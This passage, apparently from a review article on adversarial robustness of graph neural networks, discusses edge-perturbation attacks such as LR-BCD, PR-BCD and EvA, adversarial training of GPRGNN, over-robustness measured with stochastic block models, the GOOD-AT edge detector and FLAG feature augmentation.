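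On Cora-ML, LR-BCD with unlimited local budgets did about as much damage as PR-BCD, which suggests that the greedy rule weakens the attack only slightly. With local budgets limited, it did less damage but still reduced accuracy substantially.

### Results on new nodes

Gosch and colleagues kept validation and test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation. The training graph had 20 labelled nodes per class, and the models learned from pseudo-labels for its unlabelled nodes. This self-training can't leak test labels, because the test nodes are absent from the graph. A tenth of all nodes formed the test set. The attacker knew the trained model completely, and results are averages over three random splits.

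The attack budget was a percentage of the edges around the test nodes. Based on the node and edge counts of Citeseer's largest connected component, a 25% budget comes to roughly 90 edge changes for about 210 test nodes. Attacks with this budget cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 72.0% to 45.3%.

The table gives results for several models on Citeseer, calculated from the differences that they report. Adversarial training used LR-BCD with a 20% budget.

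| Model | Training | No attack | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| GAT | Adversarial | 72.8% | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| APPNP | Adversarial | 71.2% | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| ChebNetII | Adversarial | 75.7% | 61.7% | 54.0% |
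| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

Soft Median, from the same 2021 paper as PR-BCD, was the strongest existing defence in the comparison. It replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so one extreme neighbour has less influence. Adversarially trained GPRGNN beat it by 8.6 points under LR-BCD and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The two fixed filters, GCN and APPNP, were about 14 points behind GPRGNN.

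The graph attention network (GAT) is flexible in a different way, because it computes a weight for each edge from the features of the nodes it connects. Gosch and colleagues write that adversarial training did not make GAT more robust than a GCN. That fits their results for LR-BCD but not for PR-BCD. When they used PR-BCD for both training and testing, GAT kept 59.8% and the GCN 43.8%.

These figures come from only three splits, so they are not very precise. GPRGNN's 24.8-point lead over an ordinary GCN has a reported uncertainty of about 4 points. In a separate comparison in the appendix, adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 64.6% under the same attack and budget, 5.5 points less than in the main table. It still came first, ahead of a defence called GRAND at 59.7% and Soft Median at 57.1%.

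### How much of the gain comes from adversarial training

Unlike the ordinary GCN, the adversarially trained models use pseudo-labels and train on attacked graphs, and they may also have a different architecture. The next table uses the appendix's results for models with self-training alone to separate these contributions for GPRGNN under LR-BCD at 25%. Gains are in percentage points.

| Graph | Ordinary GCN | Change to GPRGNN | Add self-training | Add adversarial training | Final accuracy |
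|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | +5.5 | +12.9 | +6.4 | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | +13.8 | +5.9 | +2.4 | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | +8.6 | +8.4 | +8.9 | 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 52.8% | +1.2 | +7.8 | +12.9 | 74.7% |

Adversarial training contributed between a tenth and three-fifths of the total. On Cora, its contribution of 2.4 points was within the margin of error. Self-training remained a large source of robustness even though it could no longer reveal anything about the test nodes, probably because there were only 20 labels per class.

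This also makes the comparison with Soft Median less fair than it looks, because every adversarially trained model used self-training and Soft Median did not. On Citeseer, GPRGNN kept 50.8% without self-training or adversarial training, well below Soft Median's 61.5%, but self-training alone raised it to 63.7%. Gosch and colleagues don't report how Soft Median would do with self-training, so the size of GPRGNN's real advantage is uncertain.

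The figures support their argument about fixed filters. Adding adversarial training to self-training raised the GCN by 1.0 to 3.6 points on these four graphs and APPNP by 1.3 to 3.9. GPRGNN gained more than either on every graph. GAT gained 12 to 28 points, the most of any model on every graph except Pubmed, but it started from such low accuracy that it still finished behind GPRGNN. A flexible filter doesn't guarantee a gain. On Cora, adversarial training with LR-BCD lowered ChebNetII's robust accuracy by 1.7 points, and its clean accuracy fell to 73.2%, with large differences between splits.

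### What the filter learns without local budgets

Gosch and colleagues examined GPRGNN's learned weights to see how it had become robust. With PR-BCD as the training attack, almost all the weight went to $k = 0$ and $k = 2$, with a little on $k = 4$ and close to zero on odd $k$. After two steps, much of the information that a node sends out has travelled to a neighbour and back, so these weights mainly preserve the node's own information. The resulting filter makes almost no use of the edges. They saw this on a small social network of a karate club, where the trained model passed hardly any information between members.

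GPRGNN also stopped using the neighbours in the transductive experiments, where the attacker could likewise replace whole neighbourhoods. When the training attack was LR-BCD, which can change at most half of a node's edges, the filter continued to use them.

An ordinary GPRGNN learns a low-pass filter on these graphs, which smooths scores across neighbours. This works because papers tend to cite others on the same topic. Training with PR-BCD turned it into a high-pass filter, which emphasises how a node differs from its neighbours. With LR-BCD training, the filter stayed low-pass but used a wider range of frequencies. Another defence, EvenNet, builds part of the PR-BCD pattern into its architecture. According to *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, it ignores neighbours at odd distances.

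Gosch and colleagues conclude that a model trained without local budgets is robust but not very useful as a GNN. They also report that models do best when the training attack matches the test attack. Their results on Citeseer fit this, but their results on the other graphs mostly don't. The table below compares GPRGNN models trained with each attack and tested at a budget of 25%.

| Graph | Training attack | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
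|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |
| Cora | LR-BCD | 82.4% | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| Cora | PR-BCD | 79.9% | 72.1% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | LR-BCD | 83.3% | 74.4% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 82.5% | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | LR-BCD | 80.5% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| Pubmed | PR-BCD | 80.4% | 76.3% | 68.8% |

On Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, the model trained with PR-BCD was more robust to both attacks than the model trained with LR-BCD. The differences were only about 2 points under LR-BCD but reached 8.9 points under PR-BCD. Training with local budgets is therefore risky if the real attacker does not respect them.

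The robust model almost ignores the edges, yet it loses surprisingly little clean accuracy, from 0.1 points on Pubmed to 2.5 on Cora. Self-training may again be the reason, because the pseudo-labels already contain information from the edges. What the model learns from these labels about features and topics would carry over to new papers, unlike the memorised answers in the transductive setting. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is right, the robust model gets much of the benefit of the edges during training on these graphs, and using them afterwards adds little.

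### Heterophilic graphs and arXiv

In a heterophilic graph, neighbours tend to belong to different classes, so averaging over them makes the classes harder to tell apart. GPRGNN can handle this by learning a negative weight for direct neighbours, so that a neighbour in one class counts as evidence for another.

Gosch and colleagues tested this on a synthetic graph with two classes, where nodes from different classes were about four times as likely to share an edge as nodes from the same class. Under LR-BCD at 25%, an ordinary GCN had 45.1% accuracy, worse than guessing, and an ordinary GPRGNN had 59.6%. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack to 67.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 86.5% to 85.5%. On Squirrel, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia pages, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 28.4% to 33.8%, but the variation between splits was about as large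 as the gain.

The method did better on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science, where the number of links per node varies far more than in the citation networks. Adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 62.8% there, compared with 49.7% for ordinary GPRGNN and 35.4% for the GCN.

On arXiv the benefit nearly disappeared. Adversarial training with a 5% budget raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9% under an LR-BCD attack with a 5% budget. Under PR-BCD with the same budget, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.0% to 53.4%. It also lowered clean accuracy by one point. APPNP, which has a fixed filter, gained more under LR-BCD, rising from 52.4% to 56.5% and overtaking GPRGNN, although its clean accuracy dropped by 2.4 points.

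Gosch and colleagues suggest that arXiv's different structure explains this, since changing even 1 or 2% of its edges is very damaging. But they report in their main text that training with a 10% budget doubled the number of changes an attacker needed to make GPRGNN perform worse than an MLP, the point at which the edges do more harm than good. They also showed that the method is practical on a graph of this size, using less than 20 gigabytes of memory and about ten seconds per training pass.

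arXiv matters for another reason. All of its training nodes have labels, so self-training has nothing to add, and the experiment measures adversarial training alone. The gain of about one point for GPRGNN is hard to reconcile with the idea that a learnable filter was the main thing missing from earlier work.

### The comparison with images

From the Citeseer results, Gosch and colleagues conclude that "we close the gap in terms of the efficacy of adversarial training" between images and edge changes. The best graph defence does look about as good as the best image defence when measured by how much of an attack's damage remains after the defence. The attack on CIFAR-10 removes all 94.78 points of accuracy from an undefended network and about 20 from the best model on the leaderboard, or 21% as much. On Citeseer, LR-BCD removes 26.7 points from a GCN and 3.6 from adversarially trained GPRGNN,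 or 13% as much. For PR-BCD, the figure is 24% when training also uses PR-BCD.

On images, almost everything the defended network achieves depends on adversarial training, while on Citeseer a different architecture and pseudo-labels produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The graph results come mostly from small citation networks, and they did not hold on the one large graph.

On the four smaller citation networks, adversarial training with LR-BCD changed GPRGNN's clean accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.4 points compared with self-training alone, much less than the typical loss on images. These results show little sign of the trade-off described in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, which criticises adversarial training for tying accuracy and robustness together in one model, so that improving one tends to reduce the other.

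### Later tests

No exact replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several groups have tested parts of them. The closest is *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same inductive design. Its main comparison on Citeseer fills a gap in the original results by leaving out self-training.

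Under the LR-BCD attack at 25%, adversarial training with the same attack raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 45.1% to 53.8% and APPNP's from 56.0% to 57.8%. This supports the claim that a learnable filter gains more from adversarial training. But GPRGNN's clean accuracy without pseudo-labels was only about 59%, compared with about 71% for APPNP, so even after adversarial training it was less accurate under attack than a normally trained APPNP. The 2023 model's high accuracy appears to depend on self-training.

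Liu and colleagues also propose a different way to generate training graphs. They noticed that attacks tend to increase certain singular values of the adjacency matrix, which measure the strength of the main patterns of connection in a graph. Their method increases a chosen range of these values as well as the loss. With it, GPRGNN reached 72.9% clean accuracy and 67.9% under LR-BCD, without pseudo-labels. If the result holds up, better training graphs can replace much of what self-training contributed. It needs independent confirmation, partly because the clean accuracy did not vary over ten runs, so those runs probably didn't use different splits.

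Some newer evidence suggests that architecture alone can also improve robustness. *Convex–Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests an attack that removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. When the attack changed 20% of the edges in Pubmed, a GCN lost 23.8% of its accuracy in relative terms, while two networks with polynomial filters lost just under 8%. The attack follows a fixed rule instead of adapting to the model, so it is a much easier test than LR-BCD. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports that graph transformers, another kind of flexible model, can also learn to be more robust than classic message-passing networks.

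The largest recent benchmark, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), can't settle the matter. Its more than 453,000 experiments covered seven attacks, including PR-BCD, but they used the transductive setting, attacked individual nodes, and left out attacks designed to circumvent a specific defence. The paper found that the choice of target nodes and the way the attacked model was trained can completely distort a comparison, which is a reason to be careful with small differences between defences in separate papers.

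Stronger attacks pose the most serious challenge. *EvA*, the 2025 evolutionary search, lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, also in the inductive setting. It beat PR-BCD against an adversarially trained GCN and against Soft Median. Changing about 5% of the edges pushed the accuracy of many ordinary and defended models below that of an MLP, although Soft Median stayed above it until about 20%. Training on graphs altered by EvA made models only slightly more robust. EvA also consistently lowered accuracy more than LR-BCD under the same local budgets, so the 70.1% on Citeseer is probably an overestimate.

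## When an allowed edge change alters the true label

LR-BCD limits the changes around each node partly because a node with a largely new neighbourhood may really belong to a different class. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to give the original label for every altered input, even if the true class has changed. Hardly anyone could tell by looking whether the original label still fits a paper with three new citations, whereas people can make that check with an image.

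Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by generating graphs from a known random process, so that they could calculate each node's most probable class before and after an attack. Commonly used attack budgets often let an attacker change that class, and GNNs often kept their old prediction when it changed. (All four authors also worked on LR-BCD, which appeared in a separate paper.) A year later, another group argued that adversarial training on edges can therefore teach a model wrong information, and proposed training a detector of suspicious edges instead.

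### A graph with a known best classifier

The random process is a contextual stochastic block model. It assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws the node's features from a normal distribution centred on the mean for its class. It joins each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. Gosch and colleagues set $p$ to 0.63% and $q$ to 0.15%, so in a graph of 1,000 nodes the average node has about 3.2 neighbours in its own class and 0.7 in the other, as in Cora.

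Anyone who knows these settings and the labels of the existing nodes can calculate how probable each class is for a new node. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier can be more accurate on average.

Suppose that the features carry no information, the two classes are equally large, and a new node has two neighbours, both in class A. Compared with having no edge to a given A node, having one multiplies the odds that the new node is also in A by

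$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} \approx 4.22$$

Two such neighbours make the odds about 17.8 to 1. An edge to a node in class B divides the odds by 4.22, so an attacker who adds three of them reverses the answer:

| Added B neighbours | Probability of class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 80.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 19.2% |

Removing an A neighbour has the same effect as adding a B neighbour. Gosch and colleagues prove that these two moves alter the Bayes classifier's answer with the fewest edge changes.

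Informative node features make the true label harder to change. How informative they are depends on $K$, the distance between the centres of the two classes in standard deviations. On average, a node's features carry as much evidence as about a third of an edge when $K$ is 1, and nearly nine edges when $K$ is 5.

### Measuring over-robustness

A GNN in this example might still predict A after the third added edge. An ordinary robustness test would count that as a success, but Gosch and colleagues call it over-robustness, because the model keeps its prediction although the most probable class has changed. In a true adversarial example, the model's prediction changes although the most probable class stays the same. Both definitions apply only to nodes on which the model and the Bayes classifier agreed before the attack.

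The measure of over-robustness is

$$R^{over} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

where $f$ is the model and $g$ the Bayes classifier. To compute $R(f)$, they count the edge changes that each node's prediction withstands, divide by the node's number of edges and average over the test nodes. $R(f,g)$ includes only changes that leave the most probable class the same. If the GNN in the example gives up class A only at the fifth added edge, it withstands four changes on a node with two edges, so $R(f)$ is 2. Only the first two changes left A at least as probable as B, so $R(f,g)$ is 1 and half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

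The measure identifies models that are robust for bad reasons. A classifier that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, because no attack can change its output. Edge changes also can't affect an MLP's output, because it doesn't use the edges.

### How often common budgets change the answer

For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They joined each new node to nodes of the other class, choosing those with the most similar features, until they used up the budget. The table gives the share of nodes whose most probable class changed.

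| $K$ | Best accuracy from features alone | 1 edge | 2 edges | 4 edges | As many edges as the node has | Two more than it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 76.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

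When $K$ is 1, a model whose prediction survives every change of four edges must be wrong, by the Bayes classifier's standard, on two-thirds of these altered graphs. An attacker with a global budget of 5% of Cora's edges could change four edges at each of dozens of nodes, so the last column does not represent an extreme threat model. The problem nearly disappears when $K$ is 5, but then the features alone almost determine the class, and a GNN gains little from the edges.

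These figures come from simplified graphs with two classes and no nodes with very many neighbours. Graphs from a second random process, which does produce such nodes, gave similar levels of over-robustness.

### Over-robust networks and known labels

All six GNN architectures in the study were over-robust wherever the edges mattered. The table shows results for four of them and an MLP when $K$ is 0.5 and the attacker can make as many changes as the node has edges. The second figure in each cell is for the same model with label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges.

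| Model | Clean accuracy | Over-robustness, similar-node attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.2% → 88.8% | 35.6% → 14.8% | 26.4% → 6.9% |
| GCN | 71.5% → 86.1% | 30.3% → 20.9% | 11.4% → 3.6% |
| APPNP | 76.7% → 86.3% | 30.1% → 22.0% | 10.1% → 5.6% |
| GAT | 77.6% → 86.7% | 29.2% → 20.5% | 15.1% → 6.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 70.6% → 86.4% | 32.3% → 21.2% | 17.7% → 7.4% |

The previous table used the similar-node attack, which is weak against GNNs because they use a neighbour's features but not its label. A GCN treats a class B node with features typical of class A as one more neighbour in A. Nettack, an older attack, chooses edges that make a simplified GCN misclassify nodes. Predictions change sooner under Nettack, so fewer of them stay the same after the most probable class has changed.

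Gosch and colleagues started label propagation with the known labels, filled in the unknown ones with the GNN's predictions, and then repeatedly mixed each node's label scores with those of its neighbours. This reveals that the added neighbours are in class B, however much they look like A. Label propagation also often made the models more robust to true adversarial examples. They report no loss of clean accuracy, which is nearly right, though a GCN falls from 94.0% to 93.2% when $K$ is 3.

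Where edges mattered, the MLP with label propagation, whose learned part never uses the edges, generally had the best overall balance between over-robustness and ordinary robustness. When Gosch and colleagues discounted over-robustness, the ranking of models by ordinary robustness stayed the same under strong attacks and changed substantially only under weak ones. Comparisons based on attacks such as LR-BCD may therefore still rank defences correctly, even if they overstate each defence's useful robustness.

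The Bayes classifier is unknown for real graphs, so the evidence there is indirect. Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora-ML and connected test papers to similar-looking papers from one other class. For papers that started with a single edge, the median prediction withstood more than ten added edges. They conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust but can't confirm it.

Simple checks on the graph's overall shape don't solve the problem. Some attacks must preserve the degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on), but an attacker can still swap the ends of one edge within class A and one within class B. Both edges then join A to B, and every node keeps its number of edges. Adding a degree test to Nettack made almost no difference to the measured over-robustness. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a similar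 weakness in existing measures of how noticeable an attack is, with attackers able to lower their scores by 64% to 100% while losing little effectiveness.

### Whether the old answer is wrong

In these experiments, a node's "true label" means the best guess of someone who sees the final graph and assumes nobody has tampered with it. An attacker who adds edges can change that guess, but not the node's actual class, which the block model assigns before drawing any edges. If three of a paper's citations are forged, its topic is the same as before, and a GNN whose prediction stays the same is still right.

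However, the same graph can arise without an attack. In the worked example, about 81% of untampered nodes with two A neighbours and three B neighbours belong to class B. The classifier can't distinguish these nodes from attacked ones, so it has to give them all the same label. By the same arithmetic, class A is the better label only if more than about 38% of the nodes with this pattern are attacked A nodes. A defender who chooses over-robustness therefore accepts more errors on untampered nodes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are.

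This also limits Gosch and colleagues' theorem that robustness and accuracy do not conflict when a model classifies one newly added node. The Bayes classifier is the most accurate possible model, and it is perfectly robust because the paper's definitions use its answers as the standard. The theorem requires a family of models that includes the Bayes classifier, which, unlike ordinary GNNs, uses the labels of the node's neighbours. It also treats the most probable class on an untampered graph as correct, so it doesn't show that a model can resist forged edges without losing accuracy.

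### GOOD-AT

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, applied the same concern to adversarial training. They rewrote its objective as

$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat A}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y \mid x, S_x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x, \hat S_x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_d$ gives the true class probabilities for a node with features $x$ and original neighbourhood $S_x$, $p_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities for the altered neighbourhood $\hat S_x$, and KL measures the difference between the two. Training therefore pushes the model's prediction for the altered neighbourhood towards the true probabilities for the original one. In the worked example, the model would learn to give a node with two A neighbours and three B neighbours a 94.7% probability of being in class A, although the true probability for untampered nodes with those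 neighbours is 19.2%.

The derivation shows what a model would learn when an edge change alters the true label, but Li and colleagues do not measure how often this happens in training. When trained without local budgets, GPRGNN lost little clean accuracy but almost stopped using the edges, as one would expect if the edges contradicted the labels. Li and colleagues accept that limits for each node or edge could also solve the problem.

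Their own solution relies on a difference between graphs and images. An attacker's changes to an image blend into every pixel, whereas a false edge is a separate object that a defender can delete. Their method, GOOD-AT, treats false edges as out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the graph's original edges:

1. Train an ordinary GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
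2. Attack the clean graph with PGD. The attack draws its final edges at random, so each run produces a different altered graph.
3. On each altered graph, train a small MLP to tell the attacker's edges from the original ones. It receives the GCN's representations of the two end nodes and their original features.
4. At test time, delete every edge that at least one of these detectors flags, and classify the nodes with the GCN.

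Li and colleagues call their method adversarial training, but only its 5 to 20 detectors learn from attacked graphs. The GCN therefore can't learn the wrong labels that Li and colleagues warn about. The method can't restore edges that an attacker has removed.

The first test of GOOD-AT used the attacks from Mujkanovic and colleagues' audit, which target seven other defences. The score was the area between a model's accuracy curve and an MLP's as the attack budget grows. On Cora, a GCN that lost no accuracy would score 0.61. GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 against each set of attacks, compared with 0.42 to 0.52 for Soft Median. Its lead was smaller on Citeseer, where Soft Median beat it on one set of attacks.

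In these transductive tests, the detectors had trained on the test graph's genuine edges, so they may have partly memorised them. Li and colleagues therefore ran an inductive test in which neither the GCN nor the detectors saw the test nodes during training. With a 10% budget on Cora, PGD cut accuracy to 59.3% for the GCN and 76.0% for GOOD-AT. The next best defence, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, had 70.3% accuracy. This is good evidence that the detectors learn something general about PGD's edges.

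### Attacks that know about the detectors

Defences that look for one fixed property of false edges, such as dissimilar features, fail once an attacker avoids that property. *GPromptShield* (2026) explains their failure the same way and also presents a learned detector as the alternative. But an attacker can try to avoid a learned detector too. Learned detectors have a poor record on images, and Li and colleagues themselves cite a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

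Two adaptive attacks have full access to the detectors. The resampling attack runs PGD as usual until the final draw, then discards every edge that a detector flags and draws replacements until it has used up the budget. The penalty attack adds the detectors' scores to PGD's loss, which steers the search towards edges that look normal. The table shows accuracy on Cora for three budgets.

| Model and attack | 3% | 9% | 15% |
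|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.3% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.3% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT, penalty | 82.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| GOOD-AT, resampling | 82.6% | 79.4% | 76.5% |

The edges from the resampling attack all pass the detectors, so GOOD-AT protects against them no better than a plain GCN does. Yet they leave accuracy at 76.5%, while ordinary PGD cuts the GCN's to 66.4%. From this, Li and colleagues infer that the more damage an edge does, the further it lies from the distribution of genuine edges and the easier it is to detect. They saw a similar pattern with Metattack, a gradient-based poisoning attack that puts nearly all its changes next to training nodes. When they spread the changes evenly to get past a defence based on self-training, the GCN kept 66.8% accuracy instead of 60.3% at a 20% budget.

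Li and colleagues present the trade-off as an unproved hypothesis, and their attacks are too weak to establish it. The resampling attack doesn't use the detectors during its gradient search, so most of the search may go to edges that it later has to discard. An attack that excluded flagged edges from the start might find combinations that are both damaging and hard to detect. No experiment combined an adaptive attack with unseen test nodes. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists GOOD-AT at no more than 76.8% under ordinary PGD with the same 15% budget, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

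The block-model results partly support the trade-off. Edges to similar-looking nodes of the other class are hard to detect from features and do little damage to GNNs, but they change the most probable class as much as any other edges between the classes. GOOD-AT aims to recover the clean graph and its label, which is right when the new edges are forged. If a detector flags a paper's genuine new citations, deleting them makes the model over-robust in a different way.

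### The same problem in images

Over-robustness has a counterpart in images called invariance-based adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes what the picture shows but the model's prediction stays the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found such examples within the norm ball used to train robust classifiers, which were more vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, traces the problem to a mismatch between distance in pixel values and the differences people see. If the norm ball is too large for some images, a robust model must ignore changes that alter their true label, so the defences of the time had to trade this kind of error against oversensitivity to changes that leave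 the label intact.

The mismatch therefore occurs with images too, but it is harder to avoid on graphs. An image researcher who finds that a budget of 8/255 changes too many labels can try 4/255. But the smallest possible change to a graph's structure is one whole edge, and when $K$ is 1, a single edge changes the most probable class of 9.1% of nodes. That is close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for attacked CIFAR-10 images at the full budget.

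A CIFAR-10 label describes what the picture shows, so it becomes wrong if an attacker changes what people see. A node's label describes a paper or a customer that exists outside the graph, so forged edges don't make it wrong. People can check whether an image's label is still correct by looking at the picture, but for a node someone has to find out whether the edges are genuine.

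## Adversarial noise on node features

Unlike edges, node features can change by any amount, so PGD works on them almost exactly as it does on pixels. Researchers who trained GNNs on adversarial feature noise mostly wanted higher accuracy on clean graphs, and they achieved it more easily than image researchers do. But the gains are usually small, and random noise sometimes produces similar ones. There is also little evidence that the resulting models resist attacks.

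### FLAG

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, introduced a method called FLAG, which adds noise to node features and leaves the edges alone. Each update of the model's weights takes three passes:

1. Add random noise between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ to every feature, and compute how the loss would change with the noise and with the weights.
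2. Move each noise value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and compute both gradients again.
3. Repeat the second step once, then update the weights with the average of the three weight gradients.

With $M$ passes and a learning rate $\tau$, the update is

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the noise on one feature starts at 0.004. If the loss rises with this feature, the noise grows to 0.014 and then 0.024. If the gradients for one of the model's weights are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 at these three noise values, FLAG uses their average, 0.9. Ordinary PGD training would use only the last gradient, 1.2.

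FLAG reuses each backward pass, an idea from "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method for images. The original method updates the weights after every pass, so it trains on noise computed for slightly older weights. FLAG avoids this mismatch by keeping the weights fixed until the last pass. It also trains on noise of several sizes, which Kong and colleagues consider the main reason it beats PGD.

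Unlike PGD, FLAG has no projection step, so the noise is limited only by the number and size of the steps, to $M\alpha$. Kong and colleagues point out that node features have no accepted threshold for a noticeable change, like the 8/255 used for images. The lack of a threshold matters little if the goal is clean accuracy, but it means a defender can't specify which attacks the training covers.

For node classification, FLAG can use a larger step size for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. The loss counts only labelled nodes, so noise on an unlabelled node affects the loss only through message passing. Kong and colleagues reason that distant nodes should have less influence on a prediction, so the model should tolerate larger changes to them. The larger steps helped more on a network of products, where 8% of nodes have labels, than on arXiv, where 54% do.

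### Results on the Open Graph Benchmark

Kong and colleagues tested FLAG on the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a collection of large graph datasets with a public leaderboard. The tasks are to classify nodes, predict missing links and classify whole graphs, such as molecules. For whole-graph classification, they converted discrete features into continuous vectors and added the noise to those vectors.

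The table shows selected results, averaged over ten runs. Hits@20 and Hits@50 measure how often a model ranks true links near the top of a list that also contains false ones. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. A virtual node is an extra node connected to all the others.

| Task | Dataset | Model | Measure | Baseline | With FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
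| Nodes | ogbn-products | GAT | Accuracy | 79.45% | 81.76% |
| Nodes | ogbn-arxiv | GCN | Accuracy | 71.74% | 72.04% |
| Nodes | ogbn-arxiv | GAT | Accuracy | 73.65% | 73.71% |
| Nodes | ogbn-proteins | GraphSAGE | ROC-AUC | 77.68% | 76.57% |
| Links | ogbl-ddi | GCN | Hits@20 | 37.07% | 51.41% |
| Links | ogbl-ddi | GraphSAGE | Hits@20 | 53.90% | 63.31% |
| Links | ogbl-collab | GraphSAGE | Hits@50 | 48.10% | 48.44% |
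| Graphs | ogbg-molhiv | GIN | ROC-AUC | 75.58% | 76.54% |
| Graphs | ogbg-molhiv | GCN, virtual node | ROC-AUC | 75.99% | 75.45% |
| Graphs | ogbg-ppa | GIN, virtual node | Accuracy | 70.37% | 72.45% |

FLAG raised the score in 30 of the 34 main comparisons, and the median change across all 34 was about 0.6 points. The two largest gains, 14.3 and 9.4 points, are both on ogbl-ddi, where scores vary by about 4 to 6 points between runs. Most of the baseline scores come from the leaderboard. Kong and colleagues kept the original training settings but could tune FLAG's step sizes, which gives FLAG a small advantage.

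FLAG lowered the scores of two of the three models on ogbn-proteins. That dataset has no node features, so those two models used the average of the features on each node's edges instead. The third model, which used sums, improved slightly.

Kong and colleagues also compared FLAG with other ways of generating adversarial noise. On ogbn-products, GAT reached 81.76% accuracy with FLAG, 80.96% with eight-step PGD and 79.42% with the original free method. FLAG normally lengthens training, but a version with fewer rounds reached 80.64% in 91 minutes, compared with 88 minutes for the baseline. The comparison doesn't include random noise, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on choosing the noise adversarially.

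FLAG uses the mathematics of adversarial training, but all these scores are for clean data, and Kong and colleagues did not test whether it makes a model more robust. *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as a way to augment features.

### Why clean accuracy falls on images

On images, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) cites a typical drop of about 15% on ImageNet. In the paper's own ImageNet test, training a medium-sized network entirely on attacked images lowered clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%, even with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

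They suspected that the loss came from mixing clean and attacked images. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the internal features with the mean and variance of the current batch. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so values computed from a mixture fit neither. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both but normalises them separately. After training, it discards the normalisation layers for attacked images.

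AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) contrasts this gain with the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. AdvProp also makes training much slower, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) presents a faster version that aims to keep the benefit.

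GNNs don't seem to need separate normalisation. When Kong and colleagues tried it with FLAG on the arXiv dataset, it added only 0.07 points for a GCN and 0.02 for GraphSAGE, both well within the variation between runs.

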